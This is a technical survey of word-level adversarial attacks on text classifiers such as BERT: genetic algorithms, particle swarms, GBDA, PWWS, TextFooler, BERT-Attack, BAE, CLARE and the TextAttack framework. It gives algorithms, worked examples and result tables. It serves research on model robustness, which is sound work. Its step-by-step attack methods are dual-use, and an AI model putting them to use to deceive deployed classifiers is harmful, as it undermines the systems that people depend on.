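A genetic algorithm searches with a population of altered texts and combines the more successful ones. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, built their attack around a mutation step that changes one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours, and keep the four that a language model rates as fitting best in the sentence.
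3. Query the victim model with each of the four, and keep the one that gives the target label the highest probability.

The attack applies this step to the original text 60 times to create the first generation. The fitness of each text is the probability that the victim model gives to the target label. If the fittest text receives that label, the attack ends. Otherwise, that text passes unchanged into the next generation, and the attack fills the other 59 places with new texts. For each one, it draws two parents, with fitter texts more likely to be drawn. It then combines them by crossover, taking each word from either parent with equal probability, and mutates the result. The attack fails if no text has received the target label after 20 generations.

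Crossover can combine changes that arose separately. If one parent reads "The performance was never dull" and the other "The acting was never tedious", their child may read "The performance was never tedious". The child may also inherit neither change, so crossover can undo a replacement, which can't happen in a greedy search.

The attack succeeded on 97 percent of IMDB reviews and changed an average of 14.7 percent of the words. Repeatedly mutating a single text succeeded on 52 percent and changed 19 percent of the words. Alzantot and colleagues take this as evidence for using a population, but they don't report how many queries either method made, and the attack with a population probably had far more chances to succeed. The attack succeeded 70 percent of the time on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where it could change only one sentence of about nine words.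 Twenty volunteers gave the altered reviews their original label in 92.3 percent of their answers.

In June 2026, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady presented a genetic attack called GAversary in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. GAversary also picks words at random, which they say helps it avoid getting stuck on a solution that is best only among similar ones. It stores each text as a list of changes, such as "position 2: apples", and starts with up to five changes per text. To find replacements, it hides the chosen word, estimates an embedding for the gap from up to four words on each side, and takes the words closest to that estimate. It then keeps the one that moves the victim model's prediction furthest towards the wrong label.

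They compared it with two ranking-based attacks, BAE and A2T. The table gives the results for BERT on short reviews of films. BERT's accuracy before the attack was 84.2 percent.

| Attack | After-attack accuracy (%) | Words changed (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.8 | 12.0 | 18 |
| BAE | 36.5 | 13.7 | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5 | 20.7 | 133 |

On longer news articles, GAversary lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1 to 73.2 percent, while BAE lowered it to 81.6 percent. This comparison doesn't show how much the genetic search helps, because GAversary sets no limit on similarity or part of speech and so has more texts to choose from. GAversary is meant to leave common function words unchanged, but it changed "the screen" to "per screen" in one review, and Singh and colleagues report seeing this mistake several times. The paper's text gives a population of 60 and a limit of 20 generations,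 but its table of settings gives 20 and 30.

Other genetic attacks manage with hard labels alone.

### Particle swarms

In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) changed both the search method and the source of replacement words. They took replacements from HowNet, a database that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 minimal units of meaning, called sememes. One word can replace another if a sense of each has the same sememes and both are the same part of speech. This gave 11 to 14 candidates per word, compared with three or four from the other two methods they tested. Words with the same sememes can belong to the same category without being synonyms. For "pie", HowNet offered more than 60 words, including "cake", "pizza" and "popcorn", while the thesaurus WordNet offered no synonyms.

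Particle swarm optimisation imitates a flock of birds. Each particle is a version of the text that moves towards the best version it has found so far and the best that any particle has found. The original method moves points through continuous space, so Zang and colleagues adapted it to words:

1. Create 60 particles, each with one random word of the original replaced, and give every word in every particle a random velocity between −1 and 1.
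2. Score each particle by the probability of the target label, and stop if any particle receives that label. Otherwise, record each particle's best text so far, h, and the best text of the whole swarm, s.
3. Update the velocity of each word.
4. Decide at random whether the particle moves towards h. If it does, copy each word from h with probability sigmoid(v), where v is that word's velocity and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Then do the same with s.
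5. Possibly replace one more word at random, and return to step 2, for up to 20 rounds.

The velocity v_d of the d-th word, x_d, changes according to

v_d ← ω × v_d + (1 − ω) × [I(h_d, x_d) + I(s_d, x_d)],

where I is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the run. Particles usually move towards their own best text at first and towards the swarm's best later, which shifts the search from exploring to converging. The chance of a further random replacement shrinks as more words differ from the original and reaches zero when half of them do.

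The signs in the published formula look reversed. Suppose ω is 0.8 and a word's velocity is 0. If the word differs from both h and s, its velocity becomes −0.4 and its chance of being copied drops to 40 percent. If it matches both, the chance rises to 60 percent, but copying it changes nothing.

The attack succeeded against BERT on 91.2 percent of short film reviews, while a ranked greedy search with the same HowNet replacements succeeded on 74.8 percent. People gave the original label to 72 percent of the successful examples, compared with 90 percent of unaltered reviews, so many of the successes may have changed the meaning. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) uses the same kind of swarm to search among words linked to the original word by chains of association.

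### Optimising every position at once

Gradient descent, the standard way to attack image classifiers, needs inputs that can change by small amounts. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, made it usable on text by optimising a probability distribution over texts. Their attack, GBDA, stores a table of scores, Θ, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary. A softmax function turns each row into probabilities, and drawing one token from each row produces a text. At the start, the original token in each row has a score of 12 or 15 and every other token has 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of about 84 percent.

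Drawing a token is a jump that has no gradient, so GBDA replaces it with a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax. The weight of token j at position i is

exp((Θ_ij + g_ij)/τ) / Σ_k exp((Θ_ik + g_ik)/τ),

where the g terms are random noise, the sum runs over all V tokens, and τ is a temperature. As τ approaches 0, nearly all the weight falls on a single token. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, and gradients can flow back through it to every entry of Θ.

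GBDA minimises the sum of three terms. The first is a loss that reaches zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's score by a set margin. The second measures how improbable the text is under a language model, and the third uses a similarity score called BERTScore to measure how much the meaning has changed. After 100 steps, the attack draws up to 100 texts from the distribution and stops at the first one the victim misclassifies.

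The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1 to 2.5 percent on news articles and from 93.0 to 3.0 percent on IMDB reviews. It can also transfer between models. The researchers optimised Θ on GPT-2, then queried BERT with texts drawn from the distribution Θ defines, using only BERT's hard labels. This cut BERT's accuracy on the news articles to 8.8 percent after an average of 107 queries.

The terms for fluency and meaning are only penalties, so GBDA can sacrifice fluency or meaning for a lower loss. In one of the paper's successful examples, "There is no assigned value" became "There is varying assigned value", which changes the sentence's meaning and perhaps its correct label. The method can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. Guo and colleagues also note that Θ is far larger than necessary when most attacks change only a few words. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based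 Text Classifiers* (2022) proposes an alternative based on gradient projection and describes GBDA as the only earlier white-box attack on transformers that its authors knew of.

### Query costs

Yoo and colleagues derived each soft-label search's order of growth and counted its queries. In the table, b is the beam width, p the population size and g the number of generations or rounds. The counts are averages per successful attack on BERT with WordNet synonyms. The beam search had a width of 8, and both population methods used 60 members and up to 20 rounds.

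| Search method | Order of growth | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | n × K | 40 | 238 |
| Greedy, no ranking | n² × K | 69 | 1,480 |
| Beam search | b × n² × K | 303 | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × K | 1,063 | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × n × K | 2,078 | 28,971 |

For a text of 20 words with 10 replacements each, a beam search of width 8 makes at most 15,400 queries. It makes 200 in the first round, when there is only one text to extend. In each later round, it makes eight times as many as greedy search does. The formulas give 12,000 queries for the genetic algorithm and 240,000 for the particle swarm.

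The genetic algorithm's formula does not contain n, because each mutation tries replacements for only one word. This helps on long texts, and the algorithm needed fewer queries than the beam search on Yelp reviews. The swarm's formula contains n × K because the version that Yoo and colleagues tested generates every one-word change to a particle before picking one. Zang and colleagues describe this step as replacing a single random word, which would take far fewer queries.

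Ranking words first saves the most queries on long texts. Without a ranking, greedy search needed six times as many queries on Yelp reviews, but less than twice as many on short film reviews. On the sentence pairs that Alzantot and colleagues also attacked, it needed 19 queries without a ranking and 30 with one. On such short texts, ranking the words can take more queries than it saves.

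## 2019 and 2020: ranking followed by synonym or language-model replacement

The best-known ranking-based attacks of 2019 and 2020 replaced words instead of misspelling them, so a spelling checker could not correct the changes. The harder problem was finding a replacement that fits the sentence, keeps its meaning and still misleads the model. PWWS took candidates from a thesaurus, and TextFooler found them using word embeddings. BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE generated them with a language model.

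### PWWS

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, built an attack whose ranking depends on the replacements as well as on the original words. PWWS takes synonyms from the thesaurus WordNet and computes two numbers for each word w_i. The first is the word's saliency, s_i, which is the same as DeepWordBug's replace-1 score: the fall in F_Y(X) when the word becomes unknown. The second number is the gain from the word's best synonym. The attack tries every synonym of w_i, keeps the one that lowers the probability most, w_i*, and records

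g_i = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X with w_i* in place of w_i).

The score that orders the words multiplies the two, after a softmax has turned the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1:

H_i = g_i × exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

In "The acting was never dull", with the invented probabilities from earlier, treating "never" as an unknown word lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.75, and treating "dull" as unknown lowers it by 0.35. But replacing "never" with "rarely" lowers it by 0.10, while replacing "dull" with "tedious" lowers it by 0.30. The softmax gives "never" a weight of 0.32 and "dull" a weight of 0.21. Multiplying each weight by the drop from the replacement gives scores of about 0.03 and 0.06, so PWWS replaces "dull" first, whereas a ranking by saliency alone would start with "never".

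Saliency has limited influence on this order. Every saliency is a difference from the same F_Y(X), so two saliencies can differ by at most 1, and one weight can be at most e (about 2.7) times another. A word with a gain of 0.30 therefore always ranks above a word with a gain of 0.10, whatever their saliencies.

PWWS tries every synonym for every word before it ranks the words, so its selection step includes the synonym search that normally belongs to the transformation step. For a text of 20 words with 10 synonyms each, the attack makes 20 queries to measure each word's saliency and 200 to measure the gain from each synonym before it changes anything. It then inserts the chosen synonyms in order of score until the label changes. An attack that ranks words by deletion may also need 220 queries, but it can stop after the first few words. PWWS also measures every gain on the original text and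 never revises its choice of synonym, even if earlier replacements have made another synonym more effective.

PWWS has a separate rule for named entities such as people and places. It collects the names that never appear in training texts of the correct class, and replaces the entity with the most frequent one of the same type. TextAttack's version omits this rule because it requires the full dataset and its correct labels. The rule can also change a text's meaning. In one negative review, PWWS changed only the writer's rating, from "1/10" to "7", and the network labelled the review positive with 89.8 percent confidence. The 7 probably came from this rule, since a thesaurus would not list it as a synonym. A person might well read the new review as more favourable too.

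On IMDB film reviews, PWWS cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.6 to 5.5 percent by replacing 3.8 percent of the words. Accuracy fell less on datasets with more labels, even though the attack replaced more of the words. It fell from 90.6 to 56.7 percent on news with four topics, where PWWS replaced 17 percent of the words, and from 96.0 to 57.7 percent on questions with ten topics, where it replaced 25 percent. In a test with 100 reviews, online workers correctly labeled 93 percent of the altered texts and 98 percent of the originals.

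### Counter-fitted embeddings

TextFooler finds synonyms by looking for nearby words in counter-fitted embeddings, which Kuleshov et al.'s greedy attack and Alzantot et al.'s genetic attack had already used. In ordinary embeddings, opposites are often close together. For example, the five words nearest to "expensive" in GloVe include "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, corrected such vectors after training. Let d be 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so that d is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Their method uses gradient descent to minimise the sum of three costs:

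- for each pair of known antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the two words apart until they are at right angles;
- for each pair of known synonyms, d, which pulls the two words together;
- for each pair of words that were close neighbours in the original space, max(0, d_new − d_old), which keeps them from drifting apart.

The third term of the objective preserves information the vectors had captured from text about words that appear in neither list. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, and the procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. It raised the rank correlation between the vectors' similarity scores and people's ratings of how similar two words are from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe vectors, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram-SL999, a stronger set whose counter-fitted version TextFooler uses.

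In GloVe vectors after counter-fitting, the nearest words to "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Counter-fitting had removed the opposites, but "afford" is a verb and could not replace "expensive". The neighbours of "British" still included "London" and "BBC". An attack that uses these vectors therefore needs further checks before accepting a neighbour as a synonym.

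### TextFooler's algorithm

Jin and colleagues set out TextFooler in 30 lines of pseudocode. After copying the original text into X_adv, the text that the attack will change, the algorithm scores each word by deleting it. Write X∖w for the text without the word w. The importance of w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w), if the label stays Y;

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)], if the label changes to Z.

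When deleting a word changes the label from Y to Z, the extra term adds the rise in Z's probability to the word's score. With only two labels, Z gains exactly what Y loses, so the extra term doubles the score. Words whose deletion changes the label then always rank above the others, because deleting them lowers the probability of Y further and the fall counts twice.

TextFooler sorts the words by importance, then removes stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "when", from the ranking. Jin and colleagues do this to protect the text's grammar. The filter also protects much of the text's logic, because the stop-word list in TextAttack's version includes "not", "never", "no" and "without". In "The acting was never dull", TextFooler could rank "never" first but could not replace it. It still uses a query on each stop word, because it scores the words before filtering them.

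For each remaining word, starting with the most important, the algorithm then does the following:

1. Find the 50 nearest words in the counter-fitted embeddings, and keep those whose cosine similarity with the original word is above 0.7.
2. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. Put each remaining candidate into X_adv in place of the word. Discard it if the sentence encoder's similarity score is not above the threshold ε. Query F with the others.
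4. If any of these texts changes the label, consider only the candidates that do so, choose the one whose text is most similar to the original, and stop.
5. If none does, keep the candidate that gives the correct label the lowest probability, provided it lowers that probability at all, and move on to the next word.

The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the label.

In the example "Perfect performance by the actor", the probability of "positive" starts at 0.99, and the other numbers that follow are invented. Deleting "perfect" lowers the probability to 0.70, deleting "performance" to 0.93 and deleting "actor" to 0.95, so the importance scores of these words are 0.29, 0.06 and 0.04. (If deleting "perfect" had lowered the probability to 0.40, the label would have changed and the score would have been 0.59 + 0.59 = 1.18.) Deleting "the" or "by" changes the probability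 by 0.01 or less. The stop-word filter removes these two words, and the algorithm starts with "perfect". The table shows seven possible candidates, with ε set to 0.80. A dash means that the candidate failed an earlier check.

| Candidate | Cosine with "perfect" | Same part of speech | Sentence similarity | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.66 | – | – | – |
| perfectly | 0.83 | no | – | – |
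| clean | 0.71 | yes | 0.74 | – |
| ideal | 0.85 | yes | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| flawless | 0.80 | yes | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| impeccable | 0.77 | yes | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| spotless | 0.73 | yes | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Only "impeccable" and "spotless" change the label to "negative". TextFooler chooses "spotless" because the sentence containing it is more similar to the original. It would have chosen "impeccable" if that sentence had been more similar, even though "spotless" lowers the probability further. The attack has made 10 queries: one for the original text, five for the deletions and four for the candidates. If "ideal" and "flawless" had been the only candidates left, TextFooler would have kept "flawless", with a probability of 0.91, and gone on to "performance".

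Step 3 of the published pseudocode compares each new text with X_adv, which may already contain several replacements. Several small changes can therefore each pass this test and still add up to a large one.

The code Jin and colleagues released also differs from their description, according to notes in TextAttack. It accepts synonyms with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, not 0.7, and lets nouns and verbs replace each other. It measures sentence similarity only in a 15-word window around the replacement. The similarity formula omits a division by π, so the check allows an angle of at most about 29 degrees between the two sentence vectors instead of the intended 90.

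### TextFooler's results and errors

In 2019, BERT was among the strongest text classifiers, and Jin and colleagues noted that almost nobody had yet attacked it. Their attack, TextFooler, reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9 to 13.6 percent, changing 6.1 percent of the words and making 1,134 queries per review. Older networks did worse, with a convolutional network falling from 89.2 percent to zero after the attack changed 3.5 percent of the words.

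Jin and colleagues also tested textual entailment, in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a dataset built from picture captions, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 89.4 to 4.0 percent with an average of 60 queries. It changed 18.5 percent of the words, or one or two in a hypothesis of eight. The average similarity between the original and altered hypotheses was 0.45, compared with 0.86 for the IMDB reviews.

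Jin and colleagues attribute such low scores to the sentence encoder, which is less reliable on short texts. The released code suggests another possible explanation. Garg and Ramakrishnan, who reused TextFooler's settings in BAE, are quoted in TextAttack as saying that the similarity threshold drops to 0.1 for texts shorter than the 15-word window, which means accepting almost any new text. Most SNLI hypotheses are shorter than that. This would also explain why removing the similarity check made little difference on SNLI, where BERT's after-attack accuracy went from 4.0 to 3.6 percent and similarity from 0.45 to 0.44.

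The altered texts often failed to fool a different model. Jin and colleagues found that a recurrent network correctly classified 85.1 percent of the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT. Attacks transferred better on SNLI, where the two other networks they tested correctly classified 55 and 58 percent of BERT's adversarial examples. Adding altered texts to BERT's training data helped only a little, raising its after-attack accuracy on short film reviews from 11.5 to 18.7 percent.

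Two native English speakers judged 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered SNLI sentences. Their labels for the altered texts matched those for the originals in 92 percent of the reviews and 85 percent of the SNLI sentences. They rated grammar 4.01 out of 5 for the altered reviews and 4.22 for the originals. Later human checks gave less favourable results.

Jin and colleagues describe three kinds of error in their own examples, including confused word senses and bad grammar. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other" because "testify" is close to "show" in the sense of giving proof. It also produced the ungrammatical "A man with headphones is motorcycle" by replacing "biking". "Biking" can be a noun or a verb, but the released code allowed swaps between nouns and verbs even without such ambiguity.

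The last kind depends on the task. The premise "a kid with red hat is running" implies the hypothesis "a kid is running". Changing "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis barely alters the sentence, but the premise no longer implies it, because the kid may be a boy. A model that changes its answer from "entailment" to "neutral" is therefore right. In a film review, the same swap would not change the correct label.

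### Candidates from a language model

A thesaurus or an embedding gives the same substitutes for a word whatever sentence it appears in. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym list might replace "poor" with "broke". A masked language model such as BERT can avoid this because it is trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. An attacker can hide "poor" and use BERT to predict words that fit, such as "terrible". Three attacks from 2020 did this independently. BAE and BERT-Attack kept TextFooler's two steps and replaced only the list of synonyms, while CLARE also changed the order of the steps.

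### BERT-Attack

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, rank words by hiding each one behind a mask instead of deleting it. Let o_Y(X) be the victim's logit for the correct label, which is the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. The importance of w_i is

I(w_i) = o_Y(X) − o_Y(X with w_i masked).

The attack then changes only the most important words, up to a set percentage. This limit is 40 percent for most datasets in TextAttack, whose developers wrote to Li, Ma and colleagues for missing details.

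BERT-Attack leaves a word visible when it generates replacements for it. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", the remaining words would fit "dog" equally well. With the word visible, BERT's predictions tend to stay closer to its meaning. This also saves time, because one pass through BERT gives predictions for every position, while masking would take a new pass for each word. The drawback is that all the candidates are based on the original text, so they don't reflect replacements the attack has since made.

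For a word that BERT stores whole, BERT-Attack takes BERT's 48 most likely predictions as candidate replacements. For a rare word that BERT splits into t pieces, it takes 48 predictions for each piece and considers all 48^t combinations, or 2,304 for a two-piece word. It joins each combination into a word, uses BERT to compute each word's perplexity, and keeps the 48 words with the lowest. Skipping split words made the attack slightly weaker, leaving BERT with 7.1 percent accuracy on Yelp reviews instead of 5.1 percent.

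The attack removes stop words from the candidates and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms of the original word. It tries the remaining candidates and stops at the first one that changes the label, whereas TextFooler looks for the successful text most similar to the original. The table compares the two attacks on BERT. The SNLI figures are for attacks on the hypothesis.

| Texts | Attack | After-attack accuracy (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries |
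|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | TextFooler | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
| IMDB reviews | BERT-Attack | 11.4 | 4.4 | 454 |
| Long news articles | TextFooler | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |
| Long news articles | BERT-Attack | 15.5 | 1.1 | 1,558 |
| Short news items | TextFooler | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Short news items | BERT-Attack | 10.6 | 15.4 | 213 |
| SNLI | TextFooler | 4.0 | 18.5 | 60 |
| SNLI | BERT-Attack | 7.4 | 12.4 | 16 |

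BERT-Attack used fewer queries than TextFooler on every dataset, partly because it stops at the first success. Ranking takes one query per word and the IMDB reviews averaged 215 words, so ranking alone must account for nearly half of BERT-Attack's 454 queries there. BERT-Attack was weaker than TextFooler only on the SNLI hypotheses, and Li, Ma and colleagues suggest that an eight-word sentence gives BERT too little context.

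The comparison is not fully controlled, because the two attacks apply different similarity checks. TextFooler tests each replacement during the attack. According to correspondence that TextAttack quotes, BERT-Attack first generates all its texts and then discards those with low scores, using a threshold between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and between 0 and 0.2 for entailment. TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack uses 0.2 for every dataset.

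Accounts of the attack's speed also conflict. Li, Ma and colleagues measured 16 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42 for TextFooler, while TextAttack's developers warn that their version is "super slow" and advise using fewer candidates. It may be slow because the number of combinations for split words grows so fast with the number of candidates.

### BAE

BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, as TextFooler does, but it hides the chosen word before BERT predicts replacements. It considers the 50 most likely words and requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.8. When several candidates change the label, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. It discards predictions that are not whole words, so it does not combine word pieces as BERT-Attack does.

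BAE can also insert words. The attacker puts a mask to the left or right of an important word, and BERT fills it in. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four modes: replacing a word (R), inserting one beside it (I), doing either (R/I), and doing both at the same position (R+I). The table gives BERT's accuracy after each attack.

| Attack | Yelp | IMDB | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 85.0 | 85.3 |
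| TextFooler | 27.0 | 32.0 | 30.7 |
| BAE, R | 31.0 | 46.0 | 44.1 |
| BAE, I | 25.0 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| BAE, R/I | 16.0 | 22.0 | 20.3 |
| BAE, R+I | 12.0 | 16.0 | 19.2 |

With replacement alone, BAE was weaker against BERT than TextFooler, which uses synonyms from embeddings, on all three datasets. Against the older networks, BAE's replacements beat TextFooler's in most cases. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BERT is harder to fool with replacements generated by BERT because the attacker's model and the victim started from the same parameters. BAE's advantage came from insertion. On the short film reviews, 24.3 percent of the test texts needed at least one insertion for the R/I attack to succeed, while 12.9 percent needed at least one replacement.

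The Yelp and IMDB results come from only 100 test texts each. These were single sentences averaging 12 and 18 words, respectively, so the results are not comparable with those for full reviews. Many were also shorter than the 15-word window, and for those a much looser threshold of 0.1 replaced the threshold of 0.8.

### CLARE

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, added a third kind of edit. CLARE can replace a word, insert one after it, or merge two neighbouring words into one. With z as the new word, the edits at position i turn the text x_1 … x_n into

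replace: x_1 … x_{i−1} z x_{i+1} … x_n;

insert: x_1 … x_i z x_{i+1} … x_n;

merge: x_1 … x_{i−1} z x_{i+2} … x_n.

Merging can also delete a word, as when "New York" becomes "York". The attack merges only words inside noun phrases, which keeps more of the results grammatical.

In each case, the attack puts a mask where z will go and fills it using a small version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. RoBERTa must assign a candidate a probability above a threshold k, and the resulting text's similarity to the original must be above a threshold ℓ. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), which reuses the three edits in a beam search, gives CLARE's values as k = 0.005 and ℓ = 0.7. CLARE picks the candidate that lowers F_Y the most among those that pass both thresholds.

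CLARE does this at every position before deciding where to start. It scores each edit a as −F_Y(a(X)) and keeps only the best of the three at each position, which prevents it from merging "New York" into "Seattle" and then replacing that with "Boston". It then applies the edits in order of score until the label changes. Like PWWS, it works out every replacement before ranking the words, but it doesn't weight the scores by saliency. For 20 words and 10 candidates per edit, it could make up to 600 queries before changing anything, though the limits on merging would reduce this.

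TextAttack's version uses a greedy search instead of ranking. It compares all possible edits again after each change, so results from the library don't apply to the published attack.

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on short news items, with BERT as the target model. The original texts had an average perplexity of 62.8 (lower perplexity means more fluent text).

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Words changed (%) | Perplexity | Similarity |
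|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1 | 23.3 | 331.3 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4 | 7.9 | 90.6 | 0.71 |
| CLARE, replacing only | 66.7 | 7.7 | 85.6 | 0.72 |
| CLARE, inserting only | 68.1 | 7.2 | 93.1 | 0.74 |
| CLARE, merging only | 47.2 | 6.2 | 95.3 | 0.79 |
| CLARE, all three | 79.1 | 6.1 | 86.0 | 0.76 |

The combination succeeded more often than any single edit, which agrees with BAE's results for insertion. TextFooler did much worse here than in its own paper, where it cut BERT's accuracy on the same dataset from 94.2 to 12.5 percent, a success rate of 87 percent. One difference is that Li, Zhang and colleagues kept punctuation when training and attacking the victim model, because they had found that removing it made the model more vulnerable.

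They also found a slight advantage in attacking BERT with a different model. When BERT supplied the candidates instead of RoBERTa, the success rate fell by less than 1 point, but the attack changed 8.3 percent of the words instead of 6.1 percent. This fits Garg and Ramakrishnan's suspicion, although RoBERTa may simply be better at filling gaps.

CLARE's edits remain a reference point for fluent attacks, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) still describes them as prior work in some detail.

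### Words that fit but change the meaning

A masked language model learns which words are likely in a context, and opposites are often equally likely. When Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack masks the last word of "the food was good", BERT may suggest "bad". The new sentence is fluent and will probably change the victim model's label, but the new label would be correct because the sentiment has reversed.

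BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE all try to avoid replacements that change the text's meaning. BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible to the language model, and both it and BAE use counter-fitted embeddings to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks. BAE and CLARE rely on a sentence encoder to catch other changes in meaning. The BERT-Attack paper acknowledges that its candidates are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words. People labelled 85 percent of its altered film reviews correctly, compared with 91 percent of the originals. On entailment, where there was no antonym filter, their accuracy fell from 90 to 70 percent.

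An antonym filter misses many replacements that change a sentence's meaning, because they are not antonyms. One Yelp customer wrote that a server was new, "but that did not impact our service at all". CLARE changed "impact" to "enhance", which turns a reassurance into a mild complaint. In a film review, BERT-Attack changed "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend", which a reader might take as a joke but probably not as a criticism.

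Inserting a word can also change the meaning of a text, though it tends to score well on similarity because every original word stays in place. CLARE changed "nothing happened" to "nothing unexpected happened". It also added "Mall" to the name of a clothing shop, and the victim model changed its label from "Company" to "Building", which is a reasonable reading of the new text.

Garg and Ramakrishnan found direct evidence that the encoder misses such changes. Texts from BAE's R+I mode had higher similarity scores than those from replacement alone, but people rated them as less natural and labeled them correctly less often.

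Li, Zhang and colleagues showed people pairs of news items, one altered by CLARE and the other by TextFooler, and asked which was closer in meaning to the original. The judges chose CLARE's text 56 percent of the time and TextFooler's 16 percent. However, the researchers had told them to ignore differences in names and numbers, so the judges would not have counted it against CLARE that it changed "Los Angeles" to "Milwaukee NEXT" in one baseball report. CLARE was also no better at preserving the correct label, which people gave to 68 percent of its texts, 70 percent of TextFooler's and 71 percent of the originals.

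### Sources of replacement words compared

The table sets out where each attack finds its candidates and how the source can go wrong.

| Source | Attacks | Considers the sentence | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | PWWS | No | Wrong sense: "well shot" becomes "well hit" |
| HowNet | Particle swarm of Zang and colleagues | No | Same category, different thing: "pie" becomes "pizza" |
| Counter-fitted embeddings | TextFooler | Only in later checks | Wrong sense: "shows" becomes "testify" |
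| Masked language model, word hidden | BAE, CLARE | Yes | Opposite meaning: "good" becomes "bad" |
| Masked language model, word visible | BERT-Attack | Yes, but only the original text | Changed strength: "some" becomes "many" |

A thesaurus or an embedding can also lack a word. In one news item, TextFooler could not attack "cybersecurity" because the word was not in its vocabulary, while CLARE could replace it with "surveillance" or "encryption".

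Roth and colleagues add that readers tend to find rare words suspicious, and language models seldom suggest them. They also note that a language model needs a lot of memory and takes longer to produce candidates, and that the attacker can't store the candidates for reuse, because the same word needs different replacements in different sentences. They think the gain in quality usually outweighs these drawbacks.

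Li, Zhang and colleagues kept TextFooler's synonyms but used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to reject those that didn't fit the sentence. On the short news items, this made the texts more fluent, lowering average perplexity from 331 to 145. But the success rate dropped from 56.1 to 23.1 percent, because few of the synonyms that could fool the victim also fitted the sentence.

When CLARE drew its candidates from 200 random words instead of its language model and kept only the similarity check, its success rate rose from 79.1 to 95.7 percent, but perplexity almost doubled and similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.61. A high success rate may therefore mean only that an attack allows worse replacements.

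## 2020: TextAttack's four components, and tests of its constraints

Before 2020, a new attack often differed from older ones in its search, replacements and similarity checks all at once, so a higher success rate didn't show which change helped. Morris and colleagues also noted that researchers kept each attack in its own code repository, often tested it on different texts and victim models, and left out details needed to reproduce the results. They released TextAttack in 2020 so that researchers could build attacks from shared parts and change one part at a time.

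### The four components

Every attack in TextAttack has four components:

- a goal function, which tests for success and scores how close each text has come to it;
- a set of constraints, which test whether a rewritten text is valid;
- a transformation, which takes a text and returns a list of possible rewrites;
- a search method, which decides which rewrites to try and queries the victim model with them.

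The inequality in F(T(S(X))) ≠ F(X) corresponds to TextAttack's goal function. The formula omits the similarity requirement, which is one of TextAttack's constraints. T corresponds to the transformation, but in TextAttack the transformation only lists candidates, and the search method chooses among them. The ranking in S is also part of the search method. S can also include rules about which words to leave unchanged, such as TextFooler's stop-word filter, and TextAttack treats those rules as constraints.

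In an untargeted attack on a classifier, a text's score is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. The search method uses only a score, so it also works with other goals. With one goal function, the attack succeeds when the new translation shares no words with the original translation. With another, called input reduction, the attack removes as many words as possible without changing the label.

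Some constraints apply before the transformation and prevent changes to certain words, such as stop words, words the attack has already changed, or words in the premise of an entailment task. The others check the rewritten text. They can limit the number of letters or words that differ, require a replacement to be the same part of speech, run a grammar checker, or set a minimum cosine similarity between two words or two whole texts.

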